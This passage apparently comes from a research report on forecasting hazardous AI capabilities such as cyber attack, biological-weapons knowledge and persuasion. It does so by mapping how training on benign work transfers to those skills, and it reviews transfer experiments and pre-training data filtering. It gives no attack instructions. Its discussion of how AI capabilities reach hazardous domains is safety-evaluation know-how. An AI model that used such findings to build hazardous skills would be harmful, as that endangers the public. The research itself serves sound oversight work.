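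These choices could easily determine the result. An evaluator should repeat the forecast with several plausible stand-ins and see whether the hazards keep the same order. If persuasion ranks above biology with a salesperson as the stand-in but below it with a public relations worker, the map does not support either ranking. The similarity score that Vaccaro and colleagues proposed might help the evaluator choose stand-ins.

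No stand-in covers everything that an attacker needs. CSIS describes the attacker's resources as rungs on a ladder. An attacker may already have some, such as money, equipment or an audience, and AI can add others by writing code, making plans or troubleshooting. The forecast applies only to what a model can add, and how much that matters depends on the attacker, since a trained virologist with a laboratory needs different help from a novice.

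### Why human relatedness might carry over

The best argument for using maps of human jobs is that how closely two tasks are related depends more on the work than on the worker. Anyone looking for a security flaw in a program has to understand how the program handles unexpected input, and so does a programmer fixing crashes. If two tasks need the same knowledge and procedures, practice at one should help with the other, whether a person or a model is practising. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats a task's cognitive demands as properties of the work that change far more slowly than AI does.

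Models also learn from human work. Their first training includes code, manuals and scientific papers, and later training increasingly imitates whole jobs. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* cites news reports that Meta has begun to record its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train agents. It also describes start-ups that build virtual workplaces, with an email inbox and a chat account, where a model can practise a white-collar job. A model trained this way is exposed to skills in the combinations people use. If network administrators regularly switch between writing scripts and reading security logs, a model that learns from recordings of their work will too.

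Some evidence suggests that people and models find the same tasks hard. *BRIDGE* (2026) used item response theory to estimate task difficulty from the successes and failures of AI models alone. These estimates closely tracked how long people need for the same tasks. This gives some support for applying a map of human jobs to AI models, but the support is limited because two tasks can be equally hard without being related. Translating a contract and repairing a database might each take an expert four hours, but practice at one would do little to improve performance on the other.

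The human maps also help predict wage losses. Gathmann and Schönberg found that displaced workers lost much more of their wages when they had to move to distant occupations. Forecasting hazards requires less than estimating these losses, because the map only has to rank the hazards correctly often enough for evaluators to decide what to test first.

### Where people and models differ

People change jobs for reasons that don't apply to an AI model. Higher pay draws them into some occupations, and licences and degree requirements keep them out of others. Few software developers become microbiologists, partly because the move would require years of study and a new qualification. A labour-flow measure therefore rates the two occupations as weakly related, even though a model needs no qualification and can train on both subjects in the same week. Neffke and colleagues found that distance explained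 little of the German pattern, but they compared moves between industries, where licences matter less than between occupations. Task-overlap measures avoid most of this problem.

A deeper difference between people and models is the knowledge they start with. Much of what separates two professions for a person is the time it takes to learn the facts of the second, but a general-purpose model has already been trained on textbooks for both. Prunty and colleagues profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI, none of them among today's strongest. All six did best on stored knowledge, language and social understanding, and worst on planning and on reasoning about actions and objects. The stronger systems differed from the weaker ones mainly in planning and control of information, and relatively little in factual knowledge.

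If planning is what limits models, the most important spillover may come from training on seemingly unrelated work. Long practice at reorganising a company's accounts could make a model better at carrying out a multi-step intrusion, because both require it to keep track of a plan for hours. A map of jobs would put accounting far from penetration testing and give this training almost no weight. The map would be wrong about models even though it would still be right about how people learn, because people are limited by something different.

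Models may also do the same work differently from people. Prunty and colleagues suggest that programmers rely heavily on planning and practised procedure, while AI systems often succeed at coding through statistical pattern matching. They conclude that only comparison with results from real deployments can show where human accounts of a task mislead. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ability inversion" for models that do well on advanced reasoning but are unreliable at counting and other basic operations. A person who can prove theorems can almost certainly count, but an evaluator cannot safely infer a model's simpler skills from its harder ones.

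The forecast also depends on whether the map includes physical work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* gave zero to any task that requires a body, which was 43.9% of the tasks it scored. In the invented table, the link to laboratory technician supplies 0.8 of the microbiologist's total relatedness of 1.7. Removing the technician raises the model's density for microbiology from 0.24 to 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. An evaluator should decide what to predict before choosing the occupations, because the higher figure is better for predicting the advice a model could give about biology, and the lower one is better for indicating how much practical work that advice leaves undone.

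### Checkability as a rival predictor

A competing theory is that models improve fastest at work whose results are easy to check, whatever human job it resembles. The AI researcher Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, argues that checkability is now the most predictive feature of a task. To practise a task, a model must be able to start again after a failure, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each good one. Skills that do not meet these conditions have to improve through imitation or generalisation from other training. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. Similarly, in the economic model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), work that provides frequent and verifiable feedback generates more useful training data, which leads to further automation.

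*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* turns this idea into a map of its own. Language models scored each O\*NET task that does not require a body from 1 to 10 on eight features. These include how reliably someone can verify the result, how cheaply software can simulate the setting, and how quickly feedback arrives. If *S* is the average of the eight scores, the task's index is

100 × (*S* − 1)/9,

so an average of 5.5 gives an index of 50. Computer and mathematical occupations had the highest mean, 56.1, and construction had the lowest, 7.6.

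This index measures something different from how much language models can help with a job. The study compared it with a widely used measure of whether a language model, with extra software if necessary, could halve the time a task takes. Across all occupations the two correlated at 0.91, but mostly because both give low scores to physical work. When the comparison included only tasks that a computer can do, the correlation dropped to 0.38. With human ratings in place of a model's, it was slightly negative. Biochemists and medical scientists were among those whose desk work scored high for help from language models and low for trainability. If checkability governs progress, models should improve more slowly at biology than at coding, even in the part of biology that needs no laboratory.

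The index is a less clear guide to persuasion. Counselling jobs, which consist largely of conversation, scored 5 to 7 points above the median occupation. The median is low because many physical jobs score near zero, but a forecaster still can't assume that all work done by talking ranks at the bottom.

Three language models ranked occupations very similarly, with correlations of 0.97 between the main model and each of the others, so the scoring is stable. The study did not compare the scores with actual AI adoption or with the gains models make from training.

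Relatedness and checkability both predict that training on code will raise skill at cyber attack, the hazard that worries evaluators most. Cyber attack resembles programming, and it is easy to check because an exploit either works or fails. Telling the two theories apart requires cases where their predictions differ. Heavy training on customer support and marketing copy should raise persuasion skill if relatedness matters most, but do little for it if checkability does. Computers can check mathematical proofs, but proofs have little in common with running a network, so training on them should raise network skills if checkability matters most and do little for them if relatedness does.

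The two theories also apply at different points in the process. Benign training does not reward the model for successful attacks, so the model cannot benefit directly from attacks being easy to check. Checkability mainly affects which benign skills a company can train well, and the formula already includes those gains as *g*ⱼ. An evaluator could use the index to estimate the gains before training begins and use relatedness to estimate where they spread. Checkability offers a competing explanation only if models learn a general habit of trying something, checking the result and trying again, which then helps with any hazard that gives quick feedback.

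*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* is the most direct test so far, and it found little support for checkability or any other simple explanation. A language model entered the environments of METR's benchmark tasks and graded each task on about 25 features, mostly yes-or-no questions. The study then tested which features were associated with four AI models doing better on a task than expected from the time human experts need for it. The three features that seemed most promising in advance had small effects, one of them in the opposite direction from the one expected. In a wider set, only whether a model could solve the task by combining familiar approaches was statistically significant, and then barely, on one of three measures. Closeness to typical training tasks, the nearest thing to relatedness in the study, did no better.

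This result is weaker evidence against either theory than it may seem, because all the tasks were software tasks that a program can grade. The study therefore couldn't compare checkable work with work that is hard to check. The author still believes that models are much better at some kinds of task than others, and suspects the main reasons are how close a task is to the training data and whether a model can improve its answer in small steps.

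Broader trends give some support to the idea that AI improves faster on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on several measures since reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warns that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much. Models do still improve at such tasks. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave 12 models from a three-year period the same task of reproducing a piece of research. What looked like a sudden new ability was the end of a steady trend, which giving credit for partial success would have revealed years earlier. A forecaster who treats persuasion as safe because no program can grade it could miss a similar slow rise.

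"Hard to check" is also too broad a label. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* says that dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify is like sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. A comment published with the post predicts that AI will automate tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than the others. Some biology experiments fit that description, since the result may be clear once someone has paid for the laboratory work. Long-term political influence, however, may be hard to verify no matter how much anyone spends.

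### Other ways to fill in the map

Instead of using job switches or O\*NET ratings, evaluators could describe each kind of work by the mental abilities it demands, ask a language model how closely two skills are related, or start from a list of skills designed for AI. Researchers have built and checked all of these tools for other purposes, but they do not appear to have compared any of them with measured transfer from benign training to a dangerous capability.

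Prunty and colleagues offer the most detailed example of demand profiles. They chose 18 cognitive abilities, such as working memory, planning and understanding other people's beliefs. Two language models then rated how much of each ability nearly 20,000 benchmark questions require, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers dropped two abilities because the models' ratings didn't agree, and merged the other 16 into eight dimensions because hard questions tend to demand many abilities at once. A statistical model then compares an AI system's ability on each dimension with what a question demands, and estimates those abilities from the system's right and wrong answers.

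To validate the method, the team simulated 20 artificial systems with known abilities and checked whether the method could recover those abilities. True and estimated values correlated at 0.76 to 0.92 across the eight dimensions. However, the simulation used the same assumptions as the estimation, so it shows only that the calculation works if those assumptions are true. The team leaves testing whether they hold for real systems to future work.

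To measure what work demands, they surveyed employees and kept 410 responses. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job and, for each one, divided 100 points among the five abilities it most needed. Employees of partner companies and people recruited online gave similar answers, with an average cosine of 0.91 between their profiles for the same activity. But most activities depended on the same core of planning, memory and language. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18 activities, and the order of the other systems changed little between activities.

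That is a serious problem for a hazard map, which is useful only if it separates one kind of work from another. Generic office skills blurred the invented cosine scores in the same way. The 18 abilities also leave out specialist skills by design, so a profile could show that penetration testing and tax planning both need careful planning, but not that only penetration testing needs knowledge of networks. Demand profiles might work better as an addition to a map of jobs, because they could detect spillover through planning that a map of subjects would miss.

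Asking a language model which skills are related is much cheaper, and it works where no records exist. *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* (2026) describes a search system for AI agents' skills that was first meant to link skills people used one after another. That plan was dropped because no central log of such sequences existed and a new skill has no history. A language model judged the links instead, at a total cost of about $2.70. A hazard map faces the same lack of records, but it would be risky for it to copy how the system chooses which skills to compare. For each skill, the system first picks the eight others with the most similar descriptions, so the model may never compare two skills described in very different words.

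In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) used model ratings on a larger scale and tested them more carefully. They asked a language model to rate, from 0 to 4, how closely each of 16 robot capabilities is related to each of 52 human abilities. The model rated each of the 832 pairs 20 times, from the points of view of a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a safety inspector. To score an occupation, the researchers added up each ability's relatedness to all the robot capabilities, then averaged the totals, giving more weight to the abilities the occupation needs most. The calculation resembles the hazard forecast, with abilities in place of benign jobs.

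A second language model's ratings matched the first's moderately well on individual pairs (correlation 0.81) and almost perfectly on the final occupation scores (0.98). Errors in single pairs largely cancelled out over 52 abilities. A map with three hazards and a few benign jobs would have fewer ratings to average, so its errors would matter more.

Seven people also rated 50 of the pairs. Their average ratings correlated with the model's at 0.76, but were higher for 82% of the pairs and lower where the model rated the link as strong. The model therefore exaggerated the contrast between strong and weak links, so Sartor and colleagues advise readers to use their index only as a ranking. In a weighted sum, this kind of error would give too much weight to the few jobs that the model rates closest to the hazard. The method also treats capabilities as separable, so it cannot represent a task that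 requires several of them together, as an intrusion usually does.

Language models can supply other parts of the map. *LABOR-LLM* (2024) fine-tuned them to predict a worker's next job, which could fill gaps where few people have made a particular move. One fine-tuned model did better on job changers with longer work histories and on moves between less similar jobs. But it still predicts human careers, which also depend on licences and pay. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Prerequisite Skills?* (2025) tested whether models can identify which skills a person needs before learning another, and checked their answers against links in ESCO, the European classification of skills and occupations. Such predictions could add direction to the map by showing which skills come before others. But agreement with ESCO shows only that a model's predictions match experts' views of how people learn.

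Skill taxonomies for AI start from a list of abilities instead of jobs. Fang and colleagues divide 91 skills among 14 domains in three layers, with perception, attention and memory at the bottom, language and reasoning in the middle, and planning and moral reasoning among the domains at the top. They based the layers on the order in which children develop abilities and on which abilities seem to support others. They acknowledge that their procedure does not independently validate these dependencies, and ability inversion is a reason to doubt that models follow the human order.

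They also used language models to label 15,934 research papers with the domains each one studies, then compared how often two domains appear together with how often they would by chance. Economists calculate the same ratio of observed to expected counts from job switches. Language and reasoning appeared together 2.47 times as often as expected, while understanding other people's beliefs and handling social interaction appeared together almost 31 times as often as expected. These figures describe what researchers choose to study together, which may have little to do with whether training on one skill improves the other. None of the 14 domains is specific to programming or biology, so an evaluator would have to divide the taxonomy much more finely to distinguish a penetration tester from a microbiologist.

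## Experiments that train a model on one kind of work and test another

Job records and skill ratings can only suggest that two kinds of work are related. With an AI model, researchers can measure the transfer directly by training the model on one kind and testing it on the other. Each experiment fills one cell of a capability map. The experiments show how unevenly the gains from training spread, but few of them test a hazardous capability, and those few used small models.

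### Office work that improved programming

*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained on office tasks became better at repairing software. This result, from Surge AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, is the hardest to reconcile with a map of jobs.

The experiment used Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model that anyone can download, with 122 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The 363 training tasks involved documents, spreadsheets, slides, web research, calendars and files, and none involved software engineering. A successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use, and an early mistake, such as misreading a spreadsheet, could spoil everything that followed.

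Training began with a supervised warm-up in which the model imitated 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, at office tasks. Without the warm-up, the model would have finished too few tasks to earn much reward in reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model attempted each task eight times. A program compared each result with a list of criteria, and the reward was the fraction met.

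| Test | What it involves | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | The same kind of work as the training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks that need many software tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions correctly | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Resolving issues in real software projects | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Those scores mean that the model solved about 150 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks before training and 192 after. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed, which implies that it failed about 35 that the original had solved. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap between gains and losses. The held-out office test had only 40 tasks, of which the model solved 4 before training and 11 after.

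Ritchie and colleagues attribute the transfer to habits of working on long tasks, whatever the subject, which they call "goal-directed execution". This covers choosing a sensible next goal, keeping track of the situation, sticking to the wider requirements while working on a detail, and checking the result. The researchers looked for these habits in 103 tasks that only the trained model had passed, 77 of them from SWE-Bench Pro. A language model traced each failed attempt back to the point where it went wrong, and the researchers compared its reports with the logs.

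The original model made similar mistakes in both kinds of work. One office task was to calculate how often clicks on a homepage led to store views, and the model divided clicks by views instead of views by clicks. It flagged rates above 100% as strange but continued. In a programming task, it wrote correct code and then broke it to satisfy an outdated test. The trained model avoided both mistakes.

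Those 103 cases can't show how common the habits are, because Ritchie and colleagues picked tasks on which the trained model had done better. Counts over all 731 programming tasks are better evidence of a broad change. The share of attempts that ran a formal test of the code rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The model also reread less (14.3% of the text it retrieved was repeated, down from 22.5%), and its patches added 112 lines on average, down from 416. This doesn't prove that the new habits caused the higher score.

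The study covers one model and one training run. Ritchie and colleagues did not vary the features of the office tasks to find out which ones mattered, or compare office training with an equal amount of programming practice. They accept that greater persistence or better instruction following could explain part of the gain. The model may also have picked up general working habits from Kimi K2.6 during the warm-up, and it might have learned them just as well from Kimi's attempts at another kind of long task.

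A map based on job content would have missed this result. Clerical work and software development share few listed tasks, so the weighted sum would have predicted almost no gain in programming. To catch such cases, an evaluator would need to record how long and how interdependent the training tasks were, as well as their subject. The result also makes it more plausible that practice with company accounts could help a model carry out a long intrusion, although Ritchie and colleagues did not test any security skills.

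But a forecaster may not need a map to predict this kind of gain. If practice at long office tasks also improves performance on most other long tasks, the general capability index *G* will rise, and the simple forecast *H* = *a* + *bG* will already predict some increase in cyber skill. A much broader set of tests before and after training would be needed to decide between the two explanations.

### Where the gains fade

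Most other experiments have found less transfer. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. They used 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, code and knowledge-heavy fields such as medicine, law and finance. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points on the kinds of task they had trained on and lost 3.19 points on the rest.

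Individual models varied widely around these averages. Six of the 18 models improved outside their training field, and eight got worse even inside it. Two models from one series were trained on code by the same method, but outside code the one with 7 billion parameters lost 23 points and the one with 14 billion gained 24. A map with a single number for the effect of coding practice on other work could not predict both results.

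Because the 18 models differed in so many ways, Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained a small 1.5-billion-parameter model three times from the same starting point, each time on 40,000 problems from a different field. Training on mathematics improved its code. Training on mathematics or code did not improve its answers in the knowledge-heavy fields, and the version trained on code got significantly worse at them. The version trained on knowledge-heavy problems improved at mathematics but got worse at the knowledge-heavy problems themselves.

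Their explanation is that gains carry over between fields that use similar reasoning. Mathematics and coding both use exact steps to reach a definite answer, while legal and medical questions often require judgement about incomplete evidence. Knowledge-heavy fields also have less in common with one another, and a model trained on finance did worse on medical and legal questions than it had before.

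A map would predict roughly this result if it measured similarity of reasoning rather than of subject. The two medical benchmarks are the closest the experiment comes to testing the biology hazard, and they suggest that coding practice alone adds little to it. But the details depend on the model. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a different model of 3 billion parameters, it gained 1.41 points outside mathematics, where the first had lost 1.81. In the first model, the gap between gains inside and outside the field also widened during training before levelling off, so each cell in the map would need to specify the amount of training.

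### How the training method can reverse the effect

Training on the same problems can improve or worsen a model's other work, depending on how the model learns from them. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 open models that did well at mathematics and found that most did not carry their gains over to other fields. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently transferred their gains better than models trained by supervised fine-tuning.

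To isolate the cause, they trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same set of mathematics problems. One copy imitated full solutions written by a larger model. Another made its own attempts and received a reward when its final answer was right.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
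| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics, by similar amounts. In programming, one lost 8 points and the other gained 11. The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the difference more specifically to whether training is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from text it produced itself. On-policy training transferred better even when it was supervised.

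A likely reason is that imitating someone else's solutions changes a model more, which damages abilities outside the training. Huan and colleagues measured how far each copy's internal representations had moved from the original. The imitator's had moved more than twice as far on mathematics problems, but the two had moved almost equally far (38.2 and 36.9 on their scale) on everyday tasks such as conversation and following instructions, where the imitator lost the most. This measure therefore doesn't explain the largest losses, although the imitator's choice of words had also drifted further.

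Some of the apparent transfer may have little to do with mathematics. The base model had not yet learned to answer questions in the expected way, and it scored 10.7 on one planning test. After mathematics training, it scored 68.6 with imitation and 65.4 with reinforcement learning. Mathematics seems unlikely to have taught it to plan so well, and the model more likely learned how to respond to a test.

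The Transferability Index that Huan and colleagues use to summarise transfer can mislead if it is used to fill in a map of related skills. The index divides a model's average relative gain in other fields by its relative gain in mathematics and multiplies by 100. For other kinds of reasoning, the copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 79.6. A second imitation-trained copy, which had learned from shorter solutions, scored 741.5, although it had become worse at both programming and medical questions. Its index was so high because it had improved little at mathematics, which made the divisor small, and because its large gain on the planning test outweighed its other results in the average. Recording the points gained on each test would be safer.

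Ritchie and colleagues used imitation first and reinforcement learning second, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

### Tables of transfer between fields

A capability map needs many pairs of activities measured in the same way. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) comes close to this for benign work. The researchers first gave a 4-billion-parameter model broad supervised training on 14 million examples. They then trained five copies by reinforcement learning, each in a different field, and tested every copy in all five. The table below shows the change in points from the shared starting model on one benchmark per field.

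| Trained on | Maths | Coding | Science | Following instructions | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +19.1 | +2.6 | +15.8 | +1.7 | +0.3 |
| Coding | +3.9 | +6.9 | +3.9 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Science | +5.1 | +1.1 | +11.1 | +1.7 | −0.5 |
| Following instructions | +9.2 | +1.1 | +6.9 | +21.1 | +0.5 |
| Tool use | +3.3 | +2.3 | +3.4 | +2.4 | +9.1 |

Changes of about a point may be noise, but several of the larger ones are surprising given the subjects involved. Training on following instructions raised the mathematics score more than twice as much as training on coding did. Training on mathematics raised the science score more than training on science did. The researchers suggest this is because the science questions depend more on calculation than on scientific knowledge, but the mathematics run also used about four times as much computing time.

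Practice in an office-like environment with software tools raised the coding score slightly on this benchmark and by 7 points on an older version of it, but none of the other four kinds of training noticeably improved tool use. The coding gain agrees with the Surge AI result, in which work with office tools helped programming. The lack of improvement in tool use suggests that coding puzzles solved in a single answer do not teach a model to act over many steps.

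A harder problem for the forecasting formula is that gains from different fields don't add up. On the older coding benchmark, the starting model scored 55.9. Training on coding raised this to 65.0, and training on mathematics alone raised it to 59.6, a gain of 3.7. When the researchers combined the parameters of the two trained copies into one model, it scored 60.4, below both the coding copy and the 68.7 expected if the gains were additive. Training on both fields at once might have worked better. A copy trained on all five fields together slightly outperformed the tool-use specialist at tool use, even though the other four fields had not helped when used alone. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* also reports good results from a simple mixture of six fields. Developers normally mix their training data, so measurements from single fields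 may not predict the results of a real training run.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model in four simulated settings: household chores, online shopping, a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban, and experiments in a school-style science laboratory. The figures in the table are changes in success rate, in percentage points.

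| Trained on | Chores | Shopping | Sokoban | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chores | +60.6 | −7.8 | −4.3 | −8.0 |
| Shopping | −4.9 | +28.7 | −5.1 | −4.2 |
| Sokoban | −1.9 | −4.3 | +35.7 | −5.0 |
| Laboratory | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.1 | +20.2 |

Training in any one setting made the model worse in all the others. Liu and colleagues call a setting good for generalisation if it did less damage. Training on chores harmed performance on laboratory work more than training on shopping or Sokoban did, even though chores and laboratory work are the two most similar settings. Both involve moving between rooms and handling objects, so a map based on similarity would have put them closest together. Neither realism nor similarity of wording explained which settings did the least damage. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* also found a negligible link between similar wording and gains.

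Two other properties fitted the ranking better. One is how much information the model reads at each step, which Liu and colleagues measured by the average length of the text describing the situation. The other is planning complexity, which they measured by the average number of steps in an attempt, counting failed attempts as 50 steps, the maximum. Sokoban and the laboratory scored fairly high on both and did the least damage overall. Chores had short descriptions, and shopping needed little planning.

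Liu and colleagues tested only four settings, so many other properties would also fit the results, and they call this part of their evidence indicative. They did rule out the simplest alternative, that a model forgets more when it learns more. After further training, the Sokoban model had improved more in its own setting than the chores model had in its, but it still retained its performance better in other settings.

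They also tested the role of information by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions during training, so that the model had to pick out what mattered. Compared with training without the extra text, success in the other settings was 7.0% higher for the chores model, 33.4% higher for the shopping model and 5.7% higher for the Sokoban model. This is good evidence that richer descriptions help, but in eight of the nine comparisons the model still did worse than before any of this training. They did not manipulate planning complexity, so the evidence for its role is only correlational.

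The effect of a given kind of training also depended on what the model had learned earlier. The model used for the table had first been through a supervised warm-up on chores, shopping and laboratory work. Training it on shopping cut its performance at Sokoban by 36%, while the same training left performance about the same in a version without the warm-up. The warm-up had protected the settings it included but made Sokoban, which it left out, easier to forget. A cell measured correctly on one model could therefore be wrong for another.

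### When shared components cause interference

Some of these losses may occur because two tasks are related. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* examined which parts of a model each task relied on. The researchers blanked out the words that carried the answer and estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the correct response. For each task, they kept the 400 most important connections, which preserved at least 90% of performance. They then counted the components that two tasks shared.

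Across 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks, training on one task harmed the other more when this overlap was greater. Freezing the shared components undid part of the harm, so the overlap seems to be a cause of it.

The researchers chose pairs of tasks that make different demands, such as picking a label and writing a sentence. Two tasks that use the same components for similar purposes could well help each other, as mathematics and coding seem to. The models were also old and small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and were trained with supervised fine-tuning, the method that led to the most forgetting in the work of Huan and colleagues.

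The finding means that relatedness may predict how much a score will change but not whether it will rise or fall. An evaluator could fit a separate coefficient for each pair and allow it to be negative, but would then have to measure transfer for each pair, which the map was supposed to make unnecessary.

### From coding to security

Training a model on some programming tasks doesn't reliably make it better even at other programming tasks, though programming looks like the most natural route to skill at cyber attack. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) examined models that developers had tuned for SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software projects. The tuned models did much better than their base models on SWE-bench, but generally no better on other coding tasks. The researchers also tuned models on single tasks, such as repairing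 or completing code, and in 18 comparisons on tasks the models had not trained for, five scores improved and 13 got worse.

One tuned model did badly because it had learned to answer only in the format of its training task. Once the researchers excluded such failures, transfer was the same whether the new task resembled the training task or came from a very different collection.

There is little evidence on security itself. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that code-centred training "fails to transfer effectively" to security tasks, but they say this in a single sentence in an appendix and do not test it in that study. The same team measured this transfer in their earlier work, *Cyber-Zero* (2025), using 323 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the solver has to recover a hidden piece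 of text.

The team compared SWE-agent-LM, a model trained to do software engineering, with a Qwen2.5 model of the same size, then gave both the same security training and tested them again.

| Model | Solved before security training | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM, 32 billion parameters | 12.7% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 23.2% | 27.9% |
| SWE-agent-LM, 7 billion parameters | 0% | 16.7% |
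| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 10.8% | 16.8% |

Before the security training, the models trained on software engineering scored far below their counterparts. *Cyber-Zero* concludes that skills in debugging and code completion do not transfer to security, but the scores support a weaker conclusion. The team inspected the smaller model's attempts and found that it was failing to follow basic instructions, so its score of zero is weak evidence about its knowledge of security. For the larger pair, nearly all of the gap came from the easiest puzzles. The software-trained model solved 31 of the 91 high-school puzzles, while Qwen2.5 solved 62. On the 232 harder puzzles, the software-trained model solved 10 and Qwen2.5 solved 13.

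After identical security training, the gaps almost disappeared. This fits better with software engineering training having weakened general habits, such as using the expected format, than with it having destroyed something essential, because further training could restore such habits. The software-trained models did not finish ahead, so there is no sign that their earlier practice gave them a hidden advantage. The recovery should also worry evaluators who rely on low scores, because a model that had solved nothing became about as capable as the model it was compared with after security training.

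It is unclear which model served as the comparison. SWE-agent-LM's developers built it from Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of Qwen2.5 already specialised for programming. *Cyber-Zero* labels the comparison models as the general version of Qwen2.5, but Zhuo and colleagues report identical scores under the name Qwen2.5-Coder. If the general label is right, the gap in scores combines the effect of software engineering training with that of Qwen2.5-Coder's earlier specialisation in programming.

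The CTF-Dojo study also tested Qwen3-Coder, a newer model specialised for code. It solved 24.5% of the puzzles, fewer than the general-purpose models Kimi K2 (25.1%) and DeepSeek-V3 (30.3%). These models come from different companies and differ in much besides coding practice, so the ranking is poor evidence about transfer. No one appears to have repeated the matched comparison with a current model. All this evidence concerns narrow training of fairly weak models, whereas Anthropic partly credits general improvement in coding for the cyber skill of Mythos Preview, a far stronger model.

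### Negotiation as a partial test of persuasion

Of the skills tested in these experiments, negotiation is the closest to persuasion. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately in six settings, including haggling over a price, dividing up goods, agreeing on the terms of a job and scheduling a meeting. They then tested each resulting model in all six.

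Training in one of the six settings helped in others where the game had the same structure, and training on a broad negotiation over several issues helped in nearly all of them. Training in settings with an unusual structure didn't help in the others. The effects were also strongly directional, meaning that training in one setting could help in another much more than the reverse. All six settings require a model to look after someone's interests in a conversation, so a map that grouped them by subject would have missed most of these differences.

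The best single model that Hua and colleagues built from the six specialists averaged 0.627, about the same as GPT-4.1's 0.625, on a measure of how well the outcome served the person the model represented. That is impressive for such a small model, but the result doesn't show whether the model could change what a person believes.

Some of the gain probably also came from a greater willingness to bargain, which is a change in propensity rather than skill. Hua and colleagues found that general-purpose assistants often reveal private information without being asked and give in at the first resistance, because their training rewards them for being agreeable. When the small model acted as a buyer, only 3% of its opening offers were below its target price before training, compared with 78% afterwards, and opening low takes little skill. Sales training might likewise raise a model's score on a persuasion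 test simply by making it pushier.

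## Experiments that remove hazardous data from training

Those experiments all added training and looked for gains elsewhere, but researchers can also test for spillover by removing data. In pre-training data filtering, they delete documents on a hazardous subject before training begins, then test what the finished model can do. AI developers use filtering mainly as a safeguard, and research on newer safeguards, such as *DETER* (2026), still compares them mainly with filtering.

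Suppose a model reads nothing about dangerous pathogens but plenty of other biology. If it still answers questions about dangerous pathogens well, it must have worked out the answers from neighbouring subjects, which is spillover. If it answers badly, the ability depends on specific knowledge that the neighbouring subjects don't contain. Let *U* be the score of an unfiltered model, *F* the score of a filtered model of the same size, and *C* the score from guessing. The share of the ability that survives is

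retained share = (*F* − *C*) / (*U* − *C*).

A share near 0 points to specific knowledge, and a share near 1 points to spillover.

Filters can err in two ways, and each can be mistaken for one of these results. If a filter misses some hazardous text, the model can learn from it, which looks like spillover. Even a small amount of text can be enough, as when GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from the occasional French phrases in them (Rathi and Radford, 2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*). A filter that deletes too much also removes related benign text, and the resulting low score looks like dependence on specific knowledge.

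### Facts about dangerous biology

In the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads). Their hazard test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about subjects close to biological weapons, such as the genetic engineering of viruses. The questions test factual knowledge and are not dangerous themselves.

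The filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms. Its strict version deleted every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A two-stage version sent those documents to a classifier, a small model trained to recognise the hazardous subject, and deleted only the ones it flagged. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same amount of text.

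| Training data | Hazard questions, answer options shown | Hazard questions, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keyword filter only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
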